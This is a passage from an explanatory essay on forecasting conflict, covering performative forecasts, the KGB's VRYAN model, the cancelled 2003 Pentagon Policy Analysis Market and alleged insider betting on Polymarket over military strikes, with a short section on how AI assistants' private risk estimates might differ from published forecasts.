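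An accurate forecast may also do less good than an inaccurate one. In the prevention example, publishing 30% instead of 20% would be inaccurate, but it would cut the risk of violence from 20% to 15%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind, but that these are not always desirable. Deliberate exaggeration would probably stop working once readers noticed and began to discount the warnings. Publishing two forecasts, such as 30% if nobody intervenes and 10% if peacekeepers arrive, would be more honest and would also show officials how much intervening would reduce the risk.

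### Why a successful warning looks wrong

If a forecaster gives a massacre a 30% chance and peacekeepers then prevent it, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09. Someone who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. As Salehyan points out, nobody can easily tell afterwards whether the intervention worked or the warning was a false alarm. A government that judges forecasters only by their scores may therefore stop listening to those whose warnings were most useful.

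The Sudanese city of El Obeid is a possible example. In June 2026, as RSF fighters advanced on the city, the UN Security Council warned of an "imminent risk of mass atrocities", according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The UN Human Rights Council held an emergency session on 3 July, which Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) calls a landmark because it met before the expected atrocities. In early August the city was still under siege but had not fallen, according to Arab News' *El-Obeid* (2026).

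The warnings may have made the RSF hesitate. But the Sudanese army had also captured a town in the region in late July, securing a supply route to El Obeid (Hendawi 2026, *Sudan's army seizes town in Kordofan, easing pressure on besieged Al Obeid*). That advance could explain the delay even if the UN warnings had no effect.

### Could a forecast provoke an attack?

The closest documented case is VRYAN (an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), a computer model the KGB built in the 1970s to warn of an American first strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was later partly declassified, describes the model. About 200 KGB employees fed it military, economic and political data, and it produced a single figure for Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union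 would be safe from attack at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the figure was 45.

The KGB regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which officials would tell Soviet leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly censored passage in the review refers to a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the figure dropping below 40. If that was a real plan, an error of a few points in the model could have started a nuclear war.

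The plan to tie an attack to the model's output may not have been real. The board found no apparent link between the model and Soviet military plans, and it couldn't tell how much the model influenced the leadership. Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, in 1983. An earlier collection from the National Security Archive (2013) includes evidence that some leaders were exaggerating their fears. Because VRYAN was secret and measured the balance of power instead of estimating a probability, it is evidence about the danger of tying an attack to a model's output, not about the danger of publishing forecasts.

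American analysts made a different mistake during the same crisis. In 1984 they confidently told the president that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. The board thought they should have given each explanation a probability and then considered the harm from wrongly rejecting it. This is the reasoning behind the C/L rule. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, the chance that Soviet leaders feared war was reason enough to be careful with military exercises near their borders.

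A forecast could also lead to war without anyone planning to strike first. Salehyan imagines that South Korea, Japan and the United States put warships on alert because of a predicted North Korean attack. North Korea and China see the alert as a threat and respond, and each side's precautions make the other more nervous. The danger is realistic, since countries do misread each other's precautions, but his example is hypothetical.

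There is better evidence that fear of violence does economic damage. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which the expectation of violence lowered asset prices, and they find that violence becomes more likely and more intense when unemployment is higher. A widely believed forecast could therefore drive investors away, raise unemployment and make conflict more likely. Some evidence supports each step, but nobody seems to have traced the whole sequence back to a published forecast. Investors also read the news, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a forecast from that of the events that prompted it.

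### Repressive governments and plotters

A government that sees a high forecast of unrest in a province can send mediators or police, but one that already wants to arrest its opponents could cite the forecast as justification. A high published probability of a coup might also encourage an officer to join the plot by persuading him that other officers expect it to succeed. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, adds that forecasts could reveal the threshold at which outsiders are likely to intervene. An armed group could then keep its violence just below that level.

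These are mostly conjectures, and a national forecast may not help security services or plotters much. A security service usually has informers and intercepted messages, and plotters know more about their own plans than they could learn from any public model. A forecast that a country has a 6% risk of a coup this year adds little to what either group knows.

Detailed, recent local images and forecasts are more dangerous than a probability of war for the whole country, because they could help an attacker find where civilians are sheltering. The Satellite Sentinel Project could publish images of troops and threatened villages soon after its satellites took them. Raymond and colleagues write that they had to consider the unintended consequences of publishing them, because the armed groups would see the reports too.

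### What conflict researchers say about publishing

In 2013, Salehyan argued that conflict researchers could not hand over their forecasts and leave the consequences to officials. Statistical forecasts look scientific, so he expected them to carry extra weight in government. He wanted researchers to take part in debates about when to send aid or troops, since others would use the forecasts in those debates anyway.

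Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who produced such forecasts, replied the next day. In the passages quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Yes, Forecasting Conflict Can Help Make Better Foreign Policy Decisions* (2013), he agrees that forecasters must be honest about their limitations and pay attention to how people use their work. But he says it is "flat wrong" that officials give statistical forecasts special weight. He argues that officials will make decisions about war with or without forecasts, so it is better for their expectations to be well informed.

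The evidence since then mostly supports Ulfelder's view that forecasts have little influence. American intelligence agencies largely ignored their own prediction market, and governments did not act on the warnings about El Fasher. These cases are evidence against both the fear that a single forecast will lead a country to war and the claim that publishing forecasts saves lives.

Many researchers have since chosen to share their work openly. The conflictforecast.org team publishes its forecasts to support prevention, according to Conflict Forecast's *The Project*. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the data and code behind these systems need to be more transparent and accessible. Openness lets outsiders find errors and gives residents and small charities information that would otherwise reach only governments. Those benefits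 seem to outweigh the risks for country-level forecasts, but not for details that could help an attacker find civilians.

### One report or millions of private answers

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI assistants' answers change what people do in a crisis, so any comparison with the effects of published forecasts has to rely on reasoning.

When an early-warning system publishes a risk map, everyone can see it and knows that others can too. This shared knowledge can be dangerous. Savers may rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to, and a hesitant officer may join a coup because he thinks his colleagues have seen the same forecast. An assistant's private answer creates much less shared knowledge, so it is probably less likely to set off a panic or a coup. The difference shrinks if people post the answers online or assume that everyone else is asking the same assistant.

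The greater danger is that an assistant could give millions of people the same mistaken estimate. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If a popular assistant wrongly raises its estimate from 2% to 5%, every family that planned to leave at 3% has the same mistaken reason to go in the same week. *Performative Prediction* notes that traffic predictions can be self-defeating, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may all take it and cause a jam. An assistant that recommended one road out of a city to thousands of families could also cause a jam.

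*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the related concept of performative power, roughly how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. A company with a few hundred users has little of this power, however alarming its forecasts, but one whose assistant answers questions from a large share of a city's residents could have a great deal, even if each conversation seems harmless.

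Unlike a published report, an assistant can also take account of a user's circumstances. A report gives the same 5% forecast to a family with a car and relatives abroad as to a family caring for someone who can't travel, although leaving would be much harder for the second family. An assistant can help each family decide how high the risk would have to be before they left.

Private answers are harder to check than published forecasts, however, because outsiders can't see them to compare them with what happened. Unless the company keeps a record and publishes the results, users won't know whether events it gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time or 1%. In the aid agency's case above, that difference determines whether the trucks are worth sending.

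## Why was the Pentagon's market in Middle East forecasts cancelled?

The US Department of Defense cancelled its Policy Analysis Market on 29 July 2003, one day after two senators told reporters that it would let people bet on terrorist attacks. The designers had mainly planned for people to trade forecasts of stability and economic growth in eight countries, but their website also gave an assassination as an example. The Pentagon's second-in-command first learned of the project from a newspaper on the morning of 29 July and cancelled it within hours.

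### What the designers planned

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky research that might help the US military, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. DARPA gave a grant to Net Exchange, a small firm that built specialised markets. The firm brought in Hanson and a colleague, and later hired the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, to judge how much instability each country had suffered. The team had hoped to cover the whole world but settled for the Middle East because these judgements were so expensive.

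Traders would have predicted the political instability, military activity and economic growth of Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey in each quarter of the year, and how far the United States would be involved in each country. A few contracts would have covered wider measures, such as world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. The team expected to need about a hundred basic markets.

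The most ambitious part of the plan was to let people trade on combinations of events. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the market's website. It combines the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination happens:

| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
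|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The prices imply a 35% chance that the monarchy falls. That chance is 60% (0.30/0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives the month and 10% (0.05/0.50) if it doesn't, which an official planning a war would want to know. The prices wouldn't prove that a long war would bring down the king, since something else, such as widespread anger at America, might both prolong the war and topple him.

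With so many combinations, a trader may find nobody to trade with. In an early test, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team responded with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its prices after each trade. In laboratory tests, six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, the number needed to cover all combinations of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker was more accurate than the other methods the team tried.

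A market maker of this kind loses money on average to well-informed traders. The team budgeted $50,000 for those losses and, according to Hanson's archive, limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. In an interview for Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, Hanson put the limit at $100.

Published accounts disagree about when trading was due to start. Nextgov gives 1 August 2003, but that was the date for registration. *DARPA's FutureMAP* (Wolf, 2003) quotes the market's website, which gave 1 October as the start of live trading, with up to 1,000 traders at first and room for at least 10,000 by January. According to Hanson's archive, the team had scaled this back by late July because the Senate had voted to cut their funding. The new plan was to start on 1 September with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open the market to the public on 1 January 2004.

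### Two days in July

On 28 July, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to demand that the Pentagon stop the project. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference on a Terror Financing Scheme* (2003). Dorgan called it "unbelievably stupid".

The senators' evidence was a sample trading screen on the website. Its faint background showed some colourful examples of events that people might trade, which Net Exchange's president had put there. They included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. DARPA had given the senators an even worse example in May, when it told Congress that such markets might predict a biological attack on Israel. Wyden admitted that they were relying on "the Web site alone",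 and both men told reporters to ask DARPA for the details. Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether the team could remove the offending parts.

The project was cheap. Wyden said DARPA had spent $600,000 on it and planned to spend about $150,000 more. The $8 million in many news reports was the amount the White House wanted over the next two years for FutureMAP, the wider DARPA programme on prediction markets.

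At first the Pentagon defended the market as a way to learn about terrorists' plans, according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. This must have strengthened the impression that people would be betting on attacks. The next morning, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told a Senate committee that he had just read about the project in the newspaper and that it would end. The Washington Times (2003) quotes him as saying that DARPA's staff may have been "too imaginative". Senior Republican senators, including John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, also agreed that the market should end, according to Voice of America.

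The market was also part of a larger dispute over the office that ran it. The office was headed by John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran–Contra scandal. It also ran Total Information Awareness (TIA), a plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism, which Wyden had spent months trying to stop on privacy grounds. The Senate had already voted to cut off the office's funding, but the House had not. In a press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden called the market's cancellation "another step toward shutting down the entire TIA program". The office's research ended within two months.

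Poindexter lost his job as well. Hanson says Poindexter resigned the day after the cancellation, but the headlines in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* show that his plan to resign was reported on 31 July and that he was still leaving on 13 August. TradeSports, the Irish exchange that had taken bets on Saddam Hussein's removal, meanwhile offered a contract on whether Poindexter would still be employed at the end of the month.

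### Making money from terrorism

Wyden and Dorgan thought it was plainly wrong for a government to help people profit from atrocities, and Senator Hillary Clinton called the project "a futures market in death". Hanson told Nextgov that there was "no intention of trading in individual terrorist attacks". In *Betting On Terror* (2003), an interview with the journalist Ronald Bailey, he argued that intelligence agencies already spend money to find out about gruesome things and that a market was just another way of doing it.

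Hanson was right about the main plan, and Looney agrees that contracts on assassinations and attacks were unlikely to appear. But the designers could have added contracts on specific events as situations arose. A contract on Western casualties from terrorism would also have paid some traders more when more people were hurt. DARPA's own announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), described the research as a way to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". The market did have some connection to terrorism, though the senators badly overestimated how much.

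The comparison with ordinary intelligence work is weaker because the incentives differ. An informant can earn money by helping the police stop an attack, but a trader who has bet on the attack loses money if the police stop it. That difference remains even if it is not wrong to profit from a death one did nothing to cause, which philosophers dispute.

### Attackers betting on their own attacks

Senator Ron Wyden asked why terrorists wouldn't "just hop online and start betting" to raise money for al-Qaeda. Traders needed only a username, a password and a deposit, and the website carried a promise that DARPA wouldn't know who they were. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the market an incentive to commit terrorism.

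The small stakes are a good answer to Daschle. A plotter who put $100 on an attack at 5 cents a contract would own 2,000 contracts and make $1,900 if it happened. In practice he would make less, because his own buying would push up the price. He could have opened several accounts, but there was little money in the market to win. Looney points out that anyone who wanted to profit from an attack could make far more in ordinary financial markets, for example by betting on a rise in oil prices. He also repeats a suspicion that terrorists had bet against airline shares before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that anyone had profited from advance knowledge.

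Hanson also argued that a terrorist who bet on his own attack would be giving away his plans, so the government would be "bribing them to tell us what they are going to do". This doesn't fit well with the first defence, because if $1,900 is too little to tempt anyone into an attack, it is probably also too little to persuade a committed terrorist to reveal one. It might tempt a plotter's cousin or landlord to bet, but Wyden argued that anyone who knows about a coming attack should call the FBI, which can ask questions and make arrests. The FBI couldn't tell from a price rise in an anonymous market who knew about the attack or how they knew.

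### False prices

Terrorists might also have traded to mislead the government. Hanson replied that people already try this in financial markets, where chief executives want their share prices to look healthy, and that they lose money to traders who know better.

Bailey illustrates this with a hypothetical market in the assassination of 50 Middle Eastern leaders, of whom one is killed each year on average. Each leader starts with a 2% chance of being killed that year. Terrorists planning to kill one leader might spend enough to push the price for another, Egypt's president, up to 4%. If traders still expect one death in total, the chance for each of the other 49 leaders, including the real target, falls only to about 1.96%. The terrorists would also lose their money when Egypt's president survived the year.

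Bailey's example assumes that the plotters spread their deception across many contracts. They could do more harm by selling contracts on their real target until he looked safe, and they might accept the loss to get his guards reassigned. Other traders could correct the price only if they had reason to think it was wrong, and they would have none if the plot stayed secret. The Net Exchange team took manipulation seriously enough to run laboratory experiments on it from the start.

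The market had another problem even if everyone traded honestly. If a rising price led the government to protect a leader from assassination, the assassination would become less likely and the people who had bet on it would lose. Traders who expected this would not push the price up. Looney dismisses the objection as a straw man because the market wasn't going to offer contracts on assassinations. But when DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, cancelled the programme, he named two unsolved challenges: whether people would keep trading if the authorities used their prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the prices.

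Contracts on combinations of events might have helped, because traders could have bet on what would happen if the government took no action and lost nothing if it acted. But these contracts work best when the government's decision is public, like withdrawing troops from Saudi Arabia. If bodyguards secretly changed a leader's route, nobody could settle a bet that depended on it.

### Was the market useless?

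Dorgan called the project "nearly useless", and Wyden said the evidence that markets could predict such events was "pretty sketchy at best". Wyden wanted the government to fix basic failures first, since some agencies had not read their own files before 11 September. Hanson replied that markets had predicted elections better than opinion polls and the weather better than the National Weather Service.

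Success with elections is limited evidence about coups, because plotters, unlike voters, don't talk openly to pollsters. Looney makes a similar distinction. He thinks the market could have drawn out useful information about slow-moving matters, such as how fast the Saudi economy would grow or which prince was likely to take a throne. He expected it to be much worse at predicting terrorist attacks, the threats that most worried its sponsors, because traders with little hard information tend to follow trends and emotions. For example, two unrelated attacks close together might sharply raise the price of a contract on a third.

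Looney also thinks DARPA put too much faith in the theory that prices quickly reflect all available information. Supporters of the theory liked to cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when shares in Morton Thiokol, the maker of the faulty part, fell months before an official inquiry identified the part. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the company that now owned Thiokol fell by nearly 12%. But attention turned to foam from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen by only about 3%. Investors seem to have blamed Thiokol because they remembered Challenger, without detecting the cause of the new accident.

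Other sceptics doubted that the market could have opened at all. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, pointed out that its website had only five static pages weeks before trading was due to begin. Under a 2005 post on the economics blog Econlib, a commenter called dsquared asked how the market would hold deposits, settle disputes and satisfy regulators. Hanson answered that the team had tested its software in the laboratory and was well on the way to solving the practical problems. Outsiders can't check that claim, but a test with 100 people and $10,000 seems achievable. A public market with 10,000 traders from around the world would have been much harder to run.

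Looney suggested a compromise in which government analysts, and perhaps a few outsiders, would trade on an internal market. In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a classified market close to the one he proposed.

### Did informed journalists like it more?

Hanson later tested whether the market's bad press came from ignorance. According to Econlib, independent raters scored how favourable 396 pieces of media coverage were on a seven-point scale, and Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed. Coverage was more favourable if it was longer, mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, was a news story instead of an opinion piece, or appeared later after the scandal broke. The publication's prestige and frequency also mattered, and daily papers were less favourable than magazines. Hanson concluded that informed opinion had favoured the market and that government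 policy had followed uninformed opinion.

Hanson had a stake in this conclusion, although he sensibly used independent raters. The bigger problem is that the six signs may measure other things. Most people with first-hand knowledge of the market had built it, so an article that quoted them would sound more favourable. Later articles may have been kinder because the angriest writers had moved on. One Econlib reader suggested another reason, that "it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea".

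The study supports the narrower claim that early reports misled many people about what the market would trade. Correcting those reports would have answered some critics, but it wouldn't have persuaded anyone who understood the design and still thought a government shouldn't take bets on casualties.

### After the cancellation

In November 2003 Net Exchange announced that it would open the market itself the following March, "free of government involvement" (Route Fifty, *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life*, 2003), but it never did.

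Hanson later defended the kind of market he had denied planning. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005), an investor's blog post, summarises Hanson's argument that people might have useful information about which targets and methods terrorists would choose. The prices wouldn't need to be precise. If they could distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, officials would know which buildings to guard. Hanson proposed limiting traders' anonymity and keeping some prices secret, so that attackers couldn't use them.

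Peter found the argument somewhat plausible but saw practical flaws. To keep a price secret, the exchange would have to delay telling traders how their trades had gone and how much money they had left, which would deter many of them. He also doubted that officials would use the information well, since politicians often spend security money on their own districts regardless of the risk there.

The cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market shows how little tolerance there was for a government-sponsored market that seemed to reward violence. The senators left TradeSports alone, although it was already taking bets on whether American forces would capture Osama bin Laden. A 2010 law allows federal regulators to ban contracts on war, terrorism and assassination on the exchanges they oversee. Because the Policy Analysis Market never opened, its cancellation is not evidence of how accurate its prices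 would have been.

Most of the objections to the market applied only because people could bet money on it. If nobody can bet on a forecast, terrorists can't profit from it and traders have no reason to hope for an attack. But one of Dorgan's complaints would apply even without betting. He asked reporters to imagine being the king of Jordan, a reliable ally, and finding the Pentagon advertising odds on his overthrow. American analysts had presumably estimated that risk in private for years without offending him. Publishing an estimate under the Pentagon's name could have embarrassed the king and encouraged his enemies.

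## Do insiders profit from bets on military action?

American and Israeli prosecutors have charged members of the armed forces with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket. Senator Wyden feared something similar in 2003, though he expected terrorists to bet on their own attacks. Most of the people charged so far are soldiers, and no convictions have been reported. Data on winning bets suggest that other insiders are trading too, but can't show how many.

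### The bets on Maduro's capture

The best-known defendant is Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports allegations that Van Dyke spent about $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, including bets that Maduro would be out of power by 31 January, and made a profit of about $409,881. A trader would get that return by paying between 7 and 8 cents for contracts that later paid $1. ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026) reports that he allegedly placed most of the bets on the night of 2 January, hours before the first missiles hit Caracas.

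Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) lists five charges: using confidential government information for personal gain, stealing that information, commodities fraud, wire fraud, and making a financial transaction with the proceeds. The most serious fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, with opening statements expected the next day. Fisher's *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he had signed agreements not to disclose details of his operations.

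The trial will test whether federal commodities law covers bets on geopolitical events. Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the contracts were not "swaps", a type of financial contract that the law regulates, but failed to get the case dismissed. They now plan to argue that people did not widely regard such trading by soldiers as illegal or improper. A jury could accept that argument and still believe he traded on secrets, so an acquittal wouldn't necessarily establish what he knew. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates prediction markets, has also charged him, in what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOF Insider Trading Case Spotlights Troops and Prediction Markets* describes as the agency's first insider-trading case over bets on events.

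More American cases may follow. In August 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that federal authorities were preparing to charge a serviceman believed to have made over $1 million by betting on US action against Iran and Venezuela. The same month, Tupikova (2026) reported that Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department. A referral is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, so it is much weaker evidence than a charge.

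### Bets before the strikes on Iran

On Saturday 21 June 2025, US aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Polymarket had offered separate contracts on whether a strike would happen by each day from Thursday to Monday. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found 19 large bets on a strike at low prices in the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts, most of them placed in the hours before the bombing. The bets totalled $164,292, and the eight accounts behind them made a combined $1.8 million profit. Four of the eight bought almost only winning contracts and held nearly all of them until they paid out. Most successful traders sold at least some of theirs early, which locks in a profit in case the event doesn't happen.

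The Thursday and Friday contracts attracted only one large bet of this kind. That is suspicious, because people who merely thought a strike was coming soon would probably have bet on the earlier dates as well. But there were also public clues on the Saturday, when news outlets reported that B-2 bombers were flying west across the Pacific. Those bombers were decoys, but a trader who mistook them for the real attack would still have bet correctly.

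*Profiting from War*, a later article by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, describes one account that began betting about ten hours before the strike, staked nearly $9,000 and won more than $100,000. The account later bet on elections and headlines, which fits a regular gambler at least as well as an officer with inside information. The article also cites the analytics firm Bubblemaps, which linked nine accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost all of it from bets on US military operations. The firm's founder says luck alone can't explain those profits. He is probably right, but some of the money could have come from reading the news well or copying other traders.

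An anonymous user won nearly $200,000 by betting that the next attack on Iran would come on 28 February 2026. Polymarket gave that date a 17% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. On 27 February, the language models that Li, Li and Zhou tested put the chance of an American attack at 75–90%, without a deadline. Public evidence was enough to show that an attack was likely, so the valuable inside information was the date.

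In April 2026 a group of accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran just before President Trump announced it. The White House had warned its staff in March not to trade on non-public information. CNN's *White House warns staff against insider trading on prediction markets* notes that no public evidence linked officials to the trades that prompted the warning. Neither the Collective nor The Jerusalem Post reports charges against the owners of the accounts that bet on the 2025 and 2026 strikes.

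### The Israeli cases

Israel has pursued at least three cases. In February 2026 the authorities arrested a reservist and a civilian on suspicion of betting on the timing of military operations. Prosecutors said they would charge the two with serious security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice. In May prosecutors charged an air force officer in a similar case and said he had shown he was willing to sell information that could put the whole force at risk. He said he hadn't understood how serious his actions were because "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling". A defendant's excuse isn't evidence about the air force, but this one resembles the argument that Van Dyke's lawyers plan to make.

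The third case concerns an air force major whose arrest over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen became public in August. The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL* reports that prosecutors expected to charge him with breach of trust after a hearing. That charge is less serious than those in the earlier cases, where prosecutors accused the suspects of exploiting classified information. The Jerusalem Post's account of all three cases, published on 17 August, mentions no convictions.

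### How often longshot bets win

To find out whether such cases were isolated, the Collective examined all 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, on which people had wagered $54.4 billion. Political markets made up about 5% of the markets but attracted 36% of the money. Of these, 2,270 concerned military and defence matters, with $1.9 billion wagered.

The researchers looked for what they call longshot bets. An account makes one when it buys at least $2,500 of a contract within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win, and the share should be well below that if many of them cost 5 or 10 cents. The study found 66,425 longshot bets by 10,944 accounts:

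| Type of market | Share of longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 24% |
| What politicians will say | 24% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

The study's theory is that the number of potential insiders depends on who decides the outcome. Millions of voters decide an election, so nobody knows the result in advance. Only a politician and a speechwriter might know which words the politician will use. A military strike falls between the two, because a few leaders order it but planners, pilots, mechanics and supply officers have to prepare for it.

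Insiders can profit more from contracts on exact dates. The Collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Contracts on a particular day cost an average of 10 cents, and those covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a correct $1,000 bet would make $9,000 on a single day and $1,325 on the longer period. The Collective therefore recommends limiting how precise such contracts can be. It also recommends checking traders' identities and possibly banning the riskiest markets.

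The study found two other signs of insider trading. First, accounts that won at least 90% of their longshot bets made up 18% of accounts in markets whose outcome a government, army or other institution decides, compared with 11% in markets whose outcome the public decides. Second, in military markets, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before the market closed.

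### What the 52% can and can't show

A 52% win rate is far too high for fairly priced, independent bets, but these bets were not independent. All 19 longshots on the June 2025 strike won because of a single event, which settled the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts together.

Suppose someone placed 1,000 longshot bets at a fair price of 20 cents. If each bet depended on a different event, about 200 would win, and 520 wins would be practically impossible without some kind of advantage. If the bets were divided equally among five events, there would be a 6% chance that at least three happened and more than half the bets won. If most of the bets were on one event, the chance of more than half winning would be 20%. The Collective doesn't report how many separate events the 52% is based on, so readers can't tell from the study where the real chance falls between these extremes.

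The data do appear to be concentrated in time. Of the $35 million that traders put on winning political longshots over more than five years, $9 million came in the first ten weeks of 2026, when the United States captured Maduro and went to war with Iran. Michelle Kendler-Kretsch, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges in Task & Purpose's *Military insiders may be betting on operations more than previously known* that "statistically, low-probability events are just happening." She adds that people would normally overestimate the chance of a move from peace to war, which makes so many wins more surprising. Her expectation is reasonable, since traders in the real-money market that Strijbis and colleagues ran did overestimate the chances of its events, but a few unexpected wars could still outweigh that tendency.

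Traders can also win longshots because everyone else has misjudged the odds. The study gives Trump's victory in 2024 as an example, since markets had underestimated his chances. The same thing can happen in war. Polymarket traders gave Zelensky only a 12% chance of remaining president in 2022, and anyone who bet that he would did not need inside information to win. The study's definition covers bets on both peace and violence, and the 52% combines them.

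The paper argues that if prices were simply wrong, the winnings would be spread among many traders instead of concentrated in a few accounts. This argument is weaker than it sounds because an account that makes one longshot bet and wins has a perfect record. If a single attack makes many such bets win, it creates many perfect records. The comparison would be more convincing if it included only accounts that had bet on several unrelated operations.

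The evidence on timing has a similar weakness. Suppose a contract on an attack by 31 January closes on 3 January because the attack has happened. Everyone who bet on an attack in the twelve hours before it closed won, whether they had inside information or were guessing. The Collective also counts back from when Polymarket settled the contract, so some of the bets may have been placed after the attack. Its detailed study of the June 2025 strike excludes those bets, which makes that case stronger evidence than the overall pattern.

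Copying makes the number of insiders harder to estimate, because Polymarket's trades are public and other traders look for unusual bets to imitate. If one officer buys and thirty strangers follow, the data show 31 winners, only one of whom had inside information. The study is therefore good evidence that military markets deserve investigation, but it doesn't show what share of the winners were insiders. Investigators can learn more by finding out who owned an account and what that person knew, as they say they did with Van Dyke.

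### More accurate prices or leaked secrets?

Insiders can make a market more accurate. If a contract on a strike costs 10 cents and an officer who knows the strike is tonight keeps buying, the price rises towards the true probability. Robin Hanson made this argument in defence of the Pentagon's market, saying it would pay terrorists to reveal their plans. Some economists defend insider trading in company shares on similar grounds.

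Insider bets make the price more accurate, but only by revealing secrets. Maduro, for example, had the most to gain from an accurate price on his own capture. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* argues that a prediction based on secrets "begins to resemble a leak", and Lawfare similarly argues that prediction markets turn private information into signals that anyone can observe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* warns that the markets both reward officials for leaking and let adversaries read the leaks.

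Timing also limits the public benefit. The suspicious bets in June 2025 came within hours of the attack. An aid agency that needs several days to move food can do little with such a late warning, and a family may not have time to leave the city. But a few hours may be enough for an air-defence commander to put crews on alert or for a leader to move to another house. Some civilians near a target might also escape if they were watching the price and understood it, though this would probably be rare.

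A foreign intelligence service could act on unusual bets without being certain that an insider had placed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a strike on any given day is 1%, and that unusual buying comes before half of all strikes but also occurs on 2% of days without one. Seeing such buying would raise the service's estimate of the chance of a strike from 1% to about 20%. Even a signal this unreliable could justify an easy precaution, such as moving aircraft out of their usual hangars. There seems to be no public evidence that an adversary has used such bets to foil an operation, and the raid on Caracas succeeded despite the bets.

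Insiders also take money from other traders. When someone buys a contract for 10 cents and the strike happens, the seller loses 90 cents. Suppose public information puts the chance of a strike at 8%. A trader who sells at 10 cents makes an average of 2 cents per contract if all the buyers are guessing. If one buyer in twenty knows the strike is coming, the trader loses an average of about 2.6 cents per contract, and would have to charge about 12.6 cents to break even.

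That higher price is bad for honest buyers, and some will stop trading, which leaves fewer people to set the price in months when no insider is active. So insiders may make the price more accurate just before an attack while making the market less useful the rest of the time. Nobody has measured which effect is larger on Polymarket, but the price improves when secrecy matters most and the public has the least time to use the information.

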